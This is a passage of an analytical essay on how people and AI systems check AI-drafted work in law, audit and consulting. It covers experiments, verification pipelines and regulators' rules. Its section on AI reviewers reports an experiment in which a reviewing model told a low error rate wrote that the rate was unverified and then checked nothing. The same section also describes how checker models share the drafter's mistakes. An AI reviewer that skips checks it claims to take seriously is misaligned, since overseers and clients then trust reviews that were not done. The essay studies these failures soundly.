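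For a citation or a notice period, g is close to zero because the reviewer can find the answer in the source. On an ill-structured task, a reviewer who disagrees with the draft may just have a different opinion. Reviewers on such tasks could reduce the damage by looking again or asking a colleague before they change a draft they disagree with.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the fully correct AI about 15% of the time, even though they knew its recommendations were almost always right. Experienced recruiters seem to have done this more often than others. The AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 11 percentage points and less experienced recruiters' by 17, though the difference could be due to chance.

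Auditors can also rely on AI too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's complex accounting estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure than those who believed it came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs, so vagueness alone does not explain the under-reliance.

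Unlike the recruiters, the auditors had a client's estimate to defend or dispute. Discounting the AI's evidence meant a smaller disagreement with the client, which may have made the evidence easier to discount. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and auditors who now use language models every day may react differently. But a firm that trains its auditors only to distrust AI could make this error worse.

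### People and AI compared with either alone

Recruiters with the 85% version did slightly better than recruiters alone and much worse than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across many fields. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content.

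The experiments mostly predate current language models, and they measure average performance, but a law firm might accept a slightly lower average in exchange for fewer disastrous errors. The finding about who is better still matters because it means that human review can become less useful as AI improves, even if the reviewers stay just as good. It also suggests that firms should direct reviewers to the parts of a task where people still have information that the AI system lacks, such as a client's history.

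### Measuring detection with planted errors

The surest way to measure how often people catch AI errors is to plant the errors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) did something similar with bias. In its experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations using simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. The biased recommendations constrained people's choices.

A bias of that kind is hard to catch because each recommended candidate may be qualified, and the pattern appears only across many decisions. An AI system that tends to favour the client's preferred accounting treatment would cause the same problem in audit, where a reviewer who reads one file at a time, however carefully, may never see the pattern.

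Mattea Sim of Georgetown University planted a factual error instead. According to 24tv.ua's *Искусственный интеллект незаметно переписывает человеческие воспоминания*, another news report in Russian, 331 people watched an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian and then read an AI report of the incident. Only 45% of those whose report named the wrong road sign remembered the real one, compared with about 84% of those who read an accurate report. The participants were not professionals and nobody had asked them to check the report, so the 45% isn't a detection rate for reviewers. But the result suggests that a lawyer who attended a meeting should check an AI summary against notes made at the time rather than memory.

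Neither experiment measures how many errors a law or audit firm's own reviewers miss. A firm can estimate this by planting errors in AI drafts and mixing those drafts into the normal flow of work. If reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. Estimates for each kind of error are less certain. If the test includes ten omissions and reviewers find eight, the 95% interval for omissions is about 49% to 94%.

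Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more closely, so the firm should spread the planted errors over months of ordinary work and correct any that reviewers miss before the draft leaves the firm. To test the review of advice on a clause that no court has interpreted, a firm could leave out an important case or a contrary argument and check whether the reviewer notices. That would measure whether reviewers catch omissions, but not whether their final judgement is right.

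### Easier access to sources

The best evidence in law for making sources easier to reach is the debt-claim experiment by Worledge and colleagues, in which accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on three factual checks. But the tool gave a recommendation with each link, so the experiment doesn't show how much the links alone helped.

Links to sources should help less on less structured tasks, because they lead only to material the AI system selected as relevant. In the BCG brand case, they might have led to the spreadsheet but not the interviews.

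### Warnings and training

In Sim's experiment, a clear warning that a machine had written the report did not protect readers' memories. Instructions did affect the recruiters, who spent 10 seconds longer on each application when told they had the weaker AI. They had also seen it make mistakes during practice, so the warning may not have been the only cause. The extra time did not clearly increase correct decisions, which suggests that a warning can slow reviewers down without helping them locate errors.

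Randazzo and colleagues advise firms to train people to recognise persuasive tactics, to check facts outside the chat, and to ask for neutral answers. They based this advice on the chat logs and did not test it. The first recommendation has a little indirect support. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, people became less persuaded by an AI system as the experiment went on, perhaps because they had started to recognise its style. Reviewers might likewise become more resistant with practice, though they might also resist the AI's good arguments.

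Reviewers have better reason to check AI work against sources outside the chat than to question the model further, because each new question produces another argument to assess, while a court judgment or signed contract stays the same. When no source settles the matter, the closest substitute is a colleague who hasn't read the chat.

### Forming a view first

Many firms could ask reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, using decisions about the nutrition of meals. The methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, but people liked them less. If a firm adopts one, reviewers will probably look for ways around it.

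In the Anthropic experiment, already having a view seems to have given analysts only limited protection on judgement calls. A coin toss decided the agents' positions, so they opposed about half of the views that analysts already held. Analysts with a view ended up with the agent's choice in about 77% of cases, the average of 60% when the agent opposed their view and 94% when it agreed. The figure for all analysts was 86%, so those without a view must have matched the agent even more often. The researchers didn't assign analysts to form a view, so those who had one may have differed in other ways.

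Even when a written first view doesn't change the outcome, it lets the partner check whether the reviewer changed position after seeing the AI's answer and, if so, ask why. Without one, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often took the agent's arguments for their own. Of these analysts, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, but only 15% openly acknowledged it.

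### Accountability

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. Participants who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

Money alone may be a weaker incentive. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, but those with the 85% version still missed about half of its errors, by the estimate above. Accountability also requires knowing whose job it was to catch the error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders in which about a quarter would blame the employee who used the AI agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team.

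In the flight task, instruments showed whether a decision was right. An auditor who accepts a discount rate may not learn for years whether the forecast was sound, and even then bad luck can look like bad judgement. In such work, a firm would do better to hold reviewers accountable for what they examined and why they accepted it. A partner can assess both while the file is still open.

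## Tests of AI systems that check AI work

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so firms have an obvious reason to let AI do some of the checking as well. Suppose an AI system has drafted a market report with fifty figures and thirty citations. A firm could automate part of the check in four ways:

- A fixed rule tests one narrow property. For example, a program searches a database for each citation and flags any it can't find, or recalculates the totals.
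- A second model reviews the draft. It receives the report, perhaps with the client's request and the sources, and returns a list of suspected errors for a person or the first model to deal with.
- The firm compares several attempts. It runs the same request more than once, or on different models, and treats disagreement as a warning.
- A model sorts the outputs. It scores each one, and the firm uses those above a set score and sends the rest to a person.

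### Fixed rules and citation lookups

A fixed rule checks every citation the same way, but it tests only the property its programmer chose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 language models that had no access to the internet or a legal database. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong norm or didn't exist.

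A database search would flag norms that don't exist, but it would pass a real article that has nothing to do with the question. Somebody has to read the article to catch that error. If the database is a week behind the courts, the search will also flag genuine new judgments as missing.

Other automatic scores can be misleading. Models whose answers scored higher for relevance to the question tended, if anything, to score lower for correctness, so a firm that used relevance to pick out weak answers could have checked the wrong ones.

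### How hard an AI reviewer looks

A language model can check a figure if it can look up the source, and Lijo measured how many lookups this takes. The experiment used the briefs behind the 4.5% break-even rate, each containing nine figures. They covered the quarter ending in June 2026, too recent for the models to know from training. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or company. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief.

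| Lookups allowed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts caught | 0% | 32% | 48% | 100% |

With only 25 defective drafts at each level, the true figure for three lookups could be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. The first lookup did better than a random one, which would have checked the faulty line about 15% of the time. The reviewer did best on figures taken from another company, probably because the same number then appeared twice in the brief.

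In a second test, the reviewer chose how many lines to look up, and its prompt stated the drafter's true error rate. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, but at 5% it checked every line in 54% of them. The prompt also gave the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so the reviewer was mostly doing the calculation its instructions implied.

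The reviewer can therefore miss errors when the prompt understates the error rate. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the prompt gave the true rate. Lijo also told the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

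The reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed the error, and it missed errors only when it opened no such line. A firm could therefore avoid the problem by having its software make the reviewer do all nine lookups, whatever the prompt says about the drafter.

Lijo also compared a pipeline in which the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs and Sonnet reviewed them with having Sonnet, the stronger model, write the briefs alone. No errors got through either way, but the pipeline cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs in the whole experiment, so the comparison measures the cost and time added by a review that had nothing to find. A pipeline might still be worthwhile on a task where the cheaper model often makes mistakes.

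A fixed program scored every brief in the experiment by comparing it with data from the companies' filings. A firm that has comparable data from its own sources could run such a program on its drafts instead of using an AI reviewer.

### Errors with nothing to look up

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on errors that are harder to find. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors of different kinds. The same model then reviewed them in a new session, as did three models from other developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best of those three.

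| Planted error | Found by Claude Opus 4.6 | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Internal inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| Missing context | 13% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 had the advantage of also seeing the original request, but it still found only about a fifth of the missing functions, compared with more than half of the wrong facts and inconsistencies. Like human reviewers, these models had more trouble finding omissions than errors in the text.

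Only about 30% of the problems that either model reported matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real defects that nobody planted, but a person would have to check the whole list to find out. Outside reviewers also sometimes flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent, perhaps because it wasn't in their training data. In a law firm, a reviewing model could make the same mistake about a recent judgment.

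Asking for a second review in the same conversation was the only arrangement that scored significantly worse than a review in a new session. The score combines errors found with false alarms.

A program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors, and Song didn't check its accuracy by hand, so the percentages are approximate. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may find more errors.

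### Two models often share a mistake

In Song's experiment, using a different model for the second review caught more errors, but this may be because the second model was a stronger reviewer rather than because it was different. Two reviews by Claude Opus found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair.

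The mixed pair also missed more errors than two independent reviewers would have. Of the 150 errors, Claude Opus missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86/150), but they missed 65 in common.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

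Shared mistakes could also make a majority vote wrong, especially when some models are much weaker than others. In the test by Manrique and colleagues, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions and the weakest on 57.7%. If weaker models tend to choose the same wrong option, they can outvote the best model when it is right.

Models may agree partly because of the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, careful people will tend to choose it too. But professional work also contains tempting wrong answers, so a second check has the same problem there.

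Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The firm releases an answer when the models agree and sends the question to a person when they don't. The right-hand column assumes that the second model also fails half of the questions the first one fails, which is an invented figure. It also assumes that when both fail, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found.

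| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3 | 30 |
| Answers sent to a person | 187 | 120 |
| Share of released answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

When the models make the same mistakes, the second check is about nine times weaker. The models also disagree less often, so fewer answers go to people, and a manager who watched only the number of disagreements might conclude that the models had improved.

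Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. A firm that uses an AI judge to measure its error rate should therefore also have people grade a sample.

The overlap in errors is greatest when a model checks its own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test of 14 open models in which an average of 64.5% of the models' own errors survived self-checking. The models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

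Repeating such a check adds less each time. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of faulty drafts would together miss 4%. But if the results of any two checks on the same draft have a correlation of 0.5, then under the paper's basic model two checks together miss 12% and ten still miss 3.4%. This is because the faulty drafts that remain are increasingly ones that this kind of check can't catch.

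### Finding an error and confirming it

A reviewing model does two jobs at once when it searches a draft for problems and decides whether they matter. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate the two in a system called OSVerify, which they tested on mathematical proofs. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and each part into two again, which gives up to seven overlapping pieces, including the whole.
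2. For each piece, a model proposes possible errors and explains why each would make the proof invalid. It can see the full proof while doing this.
3. A validating model takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times.
4. The proposed error with the most "substantial" verdicts sets the score for the whole proof. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

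The researchers set the threshold so that the system would wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs, and the table shows what share of invalid proofs it then rejected. All the figures come from the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is with 16 votes on the whole proof.

| Type of problem | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Putnam100) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
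| Competition (Hard2Verify) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research (FirstProof-Eval) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the voting method's results almost unchanged on the Putnam and research problems, and didn't close the gap with OSVerify. OSVerify also did better when both methods had the same computing budget.

Nie and colleagues chose these thresholds using the same proofs they tested OSVerify on, which inflates the results. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam proofs, and OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones.

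The 5% limit on rejecting good answers doesn't protect a client from bad ones. The research set contains 59 invalid proofs and 35 valid ones. OSVerify removes 58% of the invalid proofs and at most 5% of the valid ones, which cuts the number an expert has to read from 94 to about 58. About 25 of those are invalid, so the expert still has to read them all.

A law firm could divide the work the same way, with one model proposing objections to a memo and another testing each objection against the file. The partner would then start from a few specific claims, such as that paragraph 12 relies on a clause the parties later deleted. However, experts may disagree on whether an objection to legal advice is serious, even though they can usually agree on whether an error invalidates a proof. A validator trained on one partner's views could therefore discard an objection that another partner would want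 to see.

### Rules for releasing answers without review

OSVerify filters out wrong work before a person has to read it. A release rule lets work that is probably right skip human review, so any errors it misses go straight to the client.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a way to set a rule for when to release an AI answer and when to give the task to an expert. One model writes an answer, and a second scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise the answer, up to a set number of attempts. The firm releases the first answer that reaches the required score, and an expert handles the task if none does. Before using the rule, the firm runs it on pilot tasks and has experts grade the answers it would have released.

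Suppose a firm accepts errors in up to 5% of released answers, and wants at most a 10% chance of approving a rule that does worse. It runs 400 pilot tasks. The rule would release 100 of the answers, and experts find one error among them. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no more than one error would be

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 3.7%

This is below 10%, so the firm can approve the rule. With two errors, the chance would be 11.8% and the firm couldn't approve it, even though the observed error rate of 2% is well below the 5% limit. If the pilot has fewer than 45 released answers, the firm can't approve the rule even if every answer is correct.

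A firm that tries many rules and keeps the best needs a stricter test, because one of them may pass by luck. Cho and Sun compare 30 rules at once, with three required scores and between one and ten attempts. With that many rules, one that allows all ten attempts may need 88 graded answers without an error to pass, instead of 45.

The researchers tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. With 1,000 graded answers, it usually approved no rule and sent every question to a person. With 5,000, it released an average of 24% of the answers, about 1.2% of which were wrong. Much of the grading was used to test looser rules that let through too many errors, so a firm that tested only the strictest rule would probably need far fewer graded answers. The grading came from the dataset rather than from experts, and the researchers corrected it with software and some checking by hand.

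The pilot matters because a high score from the second model doesn't guarantee a good answer. Some simpler rules skipped expert grading and released an answer after several high scores in a row. Even when a rule required five scores in a row of at least 0.95, 5.7% of the answers it released were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row removed the errors, but only 1.3% of the answers were then released.

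### When new tasks differ from the pilot

The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that the models stay the same. Suppose 95% of the answers released in the pilot were routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% were novel, with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.5%

If a new client raises the share of novel questions to 30%, the error rate rises to about 6.4%, and the firm exceeds its 5% limit even though it has changed nothing. In this example, the error rate passes 5% once about 23% of the released answers are to novel questions.

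A good scoring model might prevent this by giving novel answers lower scores, so that more of them go to an expert. Cho and Sun's results on 1,676 especially hard questions are a partial test of this. The strictest rule held up well, releasing 18% of the hard answers with an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 25% and 1.2% in the main test. A looser rule that accepted a score of 0.90 on the first attempt had an error rate of 13.5% on the hard questions.

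These hard questions came from the same dataset and still had known answers. Most were hard because they took several steps of calculation. On a novel question, both models could make the same mistake, and the second model would then give a wrong answer a perfect score. So the mathematical guarantee no longer holds when the tasks change, although a particular rule may still work.

A firm can detect the change by continuing to grade a random sample of released answers. If the true error rate had risen to 6.4%, a new sample of 100 answers would pass the test above only about 1% of the time. The firm would need a new pilot whenever its supplier updated the model, and separate pilots for kinds of work with very different error rates. On the hard questions alone, even 800 gradings weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit.

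### Which checks AI can take over

Software can take over a check when there is an agreed answer and the check doesn't rely on a model that may share the drafter's mistakes. For example, it can check whether a cited judgment exists, whether a column adds up and whether a market is the same size on page 3 as on page 30. An ordinary program can do these checks once it has the citations and figures. A language model can extract them from the text, but the firm should test how many it misses.

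AI is also suited to comparing figures with their sources, provided the software makes the reviewer open every source. Contradictions in wording are harder to find. GPT-5.4 found only about half of the planted inconsistencies, so for this check an AI reviewer can serve as an extra reader but can't replace a person.

No experiment described here shows that AI can replace an expert in finding an important omission, deciding whether a precedent supports a new argument, or judging whether a forecast is reasonable. A release rule can't replace experts either, because they have to agree on which pilot answers are wrong before anyone can calculate an error rate.

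Omissions would be the easiest of these to test. A firm that removes an important case from some of its draft memos to test its human reviewers could give the same memos to an AI reviewer. It could then compare their detection rates and count the omissions that only the AI found.

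## What professional rules require of the person who checks

Professional rules indicate how much checking regulators and courts demand, but not how much people actually do. They affect how firms divide the work because they determine who is responsible for an error that checking misses and how far that person may rely on a tool.

### The FRC's approach to audit

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the central teams that build AI tools for auditors. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance codifies good practice and isn't a response to quality failings. It leaves accountability unchanged, so the human auditor is always accountable for the audit.

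The FRC distinguishes three risks to the quality of an audit:

- **Deficient output.** The tool makes one of the five kinds of error described earlier, perhaps because the auditor gave it a poor instruction or an outdated document.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound but the auditor misreads it. For example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations.
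- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and staff use it as instructed, but the firm's method doesn't meet auditing standards. A firm might treat an AI reading of every contract as equal to close testing of a few, although the result for each contract is less conclusive.

A reviewer who catches every error in an output can still miss the other two problems, because neither is visible in the output.

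Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output from an AI tool in four ways. They can design the tool well, certify it (test it formally for a particular use before release), train staff and set rules for its use, and have people review its results or oversee its steps. The FRC lets each firm decide how to combine these measures. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be enough.

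When auditors write their own prompts, central testing provides less assurance because nobody tested those prompts. The FRC says review may then need to be more extensive. This matters most for novel tasks, because the firm has no tested prompt for them.

For agentic tools, the FRC describes oversight at control points. A tool might stop when an intermediate result is ready, before it takes a certain action, or after a set amount of time. The FRC leaves the number and placement of control points to firms, and expects them to decide based on the errors they found in testing and the harm a missed error could do.

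### Summarising board minutes

The FRC works through the example of a tool that summarises a company's board minutes, which auditors read for signs of risk. The imaginary firm designs it to work in five steps:

1. Software divides the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed label.
2. A language model summarises each meeting separately.
3. The model reads all the minutes together, looking for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
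4. The model combines these results into one summary, citing the labelled passage behind each statement.
5. The auditor reads the minutes and checks the summary against them. Where the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows about the company, or affects the assessment of risk, the auditor studies the cited passages more closely.

The prompts address the problem described earlier, the ambiguity of a bare request to summarise a document. Specialists write them in advance, specifying what matters to an audit and instructing the model to include anything that might be relevant and nothing that isn't in the minutes. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult the central team.

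The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors. It doesn't require perfect accuracy, because the auditor will read the minutes anyway. The firm also considers a more complex system that might let the auditor skip that reading, but doubts that current models would be consistent enough.

This arrangement is good at catching omissions but saves little reading time. Its main benefit is directing the auditor's attention and possibly revealing an easily overlooked theme. It also depends on the auditor reading the minutes. Someone who has just read a fluent summary may skim them, and the audit file might not show it.

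### Accepting more AI error to make the audit safer

The FRC's second example involves much less human checking. A tool reads all of a company's sales contracts, scores each for signs that the company may have misstated its revenue, and selects those above a threshold for the auditor to test. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. The auditor considers whether the selection fits what the team knows about the company, and the tool refers low-confidence decisions to a person.

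The FRC accepts this because an audit aims to reduce the total risk of missing a material misstatement, and an imperfect tool may reduce that risk more than the alternative does. Suppose 10 of 1,000 contracts contain misstatements, and the auditor has time to test 50. A random sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

Now suppose the tool picks the 50 contracts instead. There is a 30% chance that it misinterprets the relevant clause and picks none of the ten, but otherwise it picks at least one. If the auditor recognises a misstatement in any contract tested, the chance of missing the problem entirely falls from 60% to 30%, even though the tool is often wrong.

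However, auditors already choose many samples by risk. If an experienced auditor's selection would miss all ten contracts only 20% of the time, using the tool instead would make the audit worse. The firm therefore has to compare the tool with the method it replaces, and it needs a reliable estimate of how often the tool fails. If testing put the failure rate at 10% when it was really 30%, the firm might wrongly cut back its other procedures.

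Because nobody checks each score, the firm has to rely on tests before release. In the FRC's example, these tests include deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model asks for help. This safeguard may be unreliable, since models in the earlier experiments often failed to notice that something was missing. A firm could also test a few randomly chosen contracts that the tool did not select.

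### The Dutch and American audit regulators

The Dutch regulator, the AFM, requires AI output that an auditor uses as evidence to be verifiable or replicable (*12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools*, 2025). Output is verifiable if the tool shows an extract from the source document beside each answer. The AFM's example of bad practice is a tool that gives an answer with no visible source.

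When exact verification isn't feasible, such as when a model recalculates an estimate from many sources, the firm must be able to replicate the result within an acceptable margin, using a tested version of the model. Replication protects less than verification because a model can repeat the same mistake.

The AFM holds the auditor ultimately responsible and lets the auditor decide when more human checking is needed. It found that it wasn't always clear where auditors had used AI, and a partner who doesn't know where AI was used can't adjust the review accordingly. The AFM praises one practice that is close to a compulsory control point, in which the software doesn't continue until the auditor confirms having reviewed the current output. In another practice it praises, auditors assess the risk of fraud themselves before asking the AI system what they missed.

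A confirmation box forces an auditor to pause, but the auditor can learn to click through it without checking carefully. The AFM presents its building blocks as a framework for firms to evaluate themselves, and lets them decide which ones they need. But it plans to pay more attention to the controlled use of such tools in future inspections.

The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), relies on more general standards. Its amendments to the standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk cover the analysis of electronic information with software (Federal Register, 2024). CalCPA, an association of Californian accountants, points out that the amendments don't specifically cover AI and that firms have no formal safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect them from blame.

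Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, reports that the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. It also reports that the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI. The board is researching whether technology calls for new guidance or standards, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI*. The PCAOB (2025) has published examples for one of the amended paragraphs, which covers the reliability of electronic information that a company receives from external sources and gives to its auditor.

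For now, American auditors have to apply the ordinary standard on supervision. The amount of supervision it requires depends on the nature of the work, the risk of misstatement, and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person doing the work. To judge an AI tool's ability, a firm needs test results on similar tasks.

Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns auditors about AI and PE* reports that a PCAOB speaker said supervision and review remain fundamental and will stay a focus of inspections. Because there is no AI-specific standard, a firm may not learn that its checking was inadequate until an inspection, after the audit is over.

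### American lawyers and the duty to supervise

The American Bar Association's (ABA) Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, also makes the amount of required checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. Brainstorming may need even less checking.

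The ABA doesn't specify how large the test should be. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 60 summaries without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 5%. They are also weak evidence of accuracy on the remaining contracts if those contain unusual terms.

Another part of the opinion says a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify less verification. An article in the National Law Review objects that suppliers constantly change their models and safeguards, so a tool that worked last week may not work today. The ABA calls these tools "a rapidly moving target" in the same opinion.

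The objection is strongest when experience means only that nobody has noticed a problem. A recorded test is better evidence, but it also goes out of date. The FRC deals with this more directly by suggesting that a tool be certified again when an update materially changes its performance.

The duty to supervise comes from the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form that each state adopts. Rule 5.1 requires partners to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and requires supervising lawyers to do the same for those they supervise. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for help from nonlawyers. In Opinion 512, the ABA applies both rules to generative AI and expects managers to set clear policies on its use.

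Under these rules, a partner is responsible for an associate's breach if the partner ordered or approved the conduct, or learned of it in time to prevent the harm and failed to act. An associate's false filing doesn't automatically put the partner in breach. The rules therefore require a working system of supervision, but not that a partner personally check every output.

Opinion 512 also allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for checking AI work. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing an AI system may charge for those minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the system saved.

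### Court documents

The standard is higher when a document goes to court. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies its contents after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". What is reasonable can depend on factors such as the time available, but a lawyer would find it hard to justify not looking up a case when that takes a minute. If the court imposes a penalty, it must normally hold the law firm jointly responsible.

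In Opinion 512, the ABA also tells lawyers to review AI output and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. These errors include making misleading arguments and leaving out authorities that the court would have to follow, so confirming that the citations exist isn't enough.

The English courts stated the duty most firmly in the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work, whether to advise a client or argue a case. These sources include the official databases of legislation and judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers, but would not include a second chatbot.

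The duty also covers lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI. The High Court compared this to relying on the work of a trainee. A solicitor can't assume that a barrister has checked the citations, and neither can assume that the client has. If both lawyers follow this rule, they will each check the citations, so there is more than one chance to catch a false one.

The duty is nearly absolute, in that the judgment has no exception for minor points or for tools with a good record, but the penalty depends on the circumstances. Carelessness alone isn't contempt of court, which requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief in it. A careless lawyer can still expect the court to refer the matter to a regulator, and the court said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

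The duty is narrower when the problem is an omission. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases and legislation "of which the lawyer is aware". If an AI system leaves out a case that damages the client's argument and the lawyer never learns of it, the lawyer hasn't broken that rule. The general duty of competence still applies, but it is harder to decide whether a competent lawyer would have found the case than whether a citation is false.

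### Consulting contracts and disclosure

Management consultants generally need no licence, so they have no equivalent body of rules on checking. Their duties come mainly from the contract. English law adds a basic term that a business supplying a service will use reasonable care and skill, but the parties still have to work out what that means for an AI-assisted market study. Contracts also often limit how much the client can recover.

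Some public buyers have begun to ask suppliers about AI. A UK government procurement note from February 2025, PPN 017, suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders and whether the service itself will use AI. It also suggests asking them to confirm that they checked any AI-written material for accuracy. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a clause that would make contractors disclose the AI systems they use to do the work.

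A client learns from a disclosure that AI was involved, but not whether anyone looked for errors or was likely to find them. The disclosure can still help the client decide what to ask next. A vague promise of "human review" adds little, because a consultant who skims a report for ten minutes has arguably kept that promise.

A clause would be easier to enforce if it named the checks. For example, a client could require the consultants to open every cited source, recalculate every total and record who did each check. For advice such as which brand to invest in, the client could ask for the strongest evidence against the recommendation and why the consultants didn't find that evidence decisive. That wouldn't prove the advice right, but it would show the client what the consultants had considered.

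### Why audit allows lighter review than the courts

| Rule | Facts that a source can settle | Judgements with no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance | Review depends on testing, use and risk | A reviewer may need to form an independent view |
| AFM building blocks | Evidence must be verifiable or replicable | The auditor decides, and AI may help to find blind spots |
| US Rule 11 | Reasonable inquiry before signing | A legal argument must not be frivolous |
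| High Court judgment and conduct rules | Check legal research against authoritative sources | An argument must be properly arguable |
| Consulting contract | Any checks that the contract names | Usually reasonable care and skill |

The time needed for checking explains much of the difference between the courts and the audit regulators. Suppose a lawyer can confirm that a case exists in three minutes, and a false citation wastes 100 hours in extra hearings and lost work. Under the formula in the theory section, a check that always works is worth doing when more than one citation in 2,000 is false. If the lawyer also spends half an hour reading the case to see whether it supports the argument, the break-even rate is about one in 200. A rule that lawyers must always check is therefore sensible unless the tool is extremely reliable.

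Auditors cannot easily check every conclusion about thousands of contracts. They also aim for reasonable assurance, not certainty, and other audit procedures may reveal an error that one tool missed. But a judge may have no second source of evidence, because the court relies on lawyers not to present false material.

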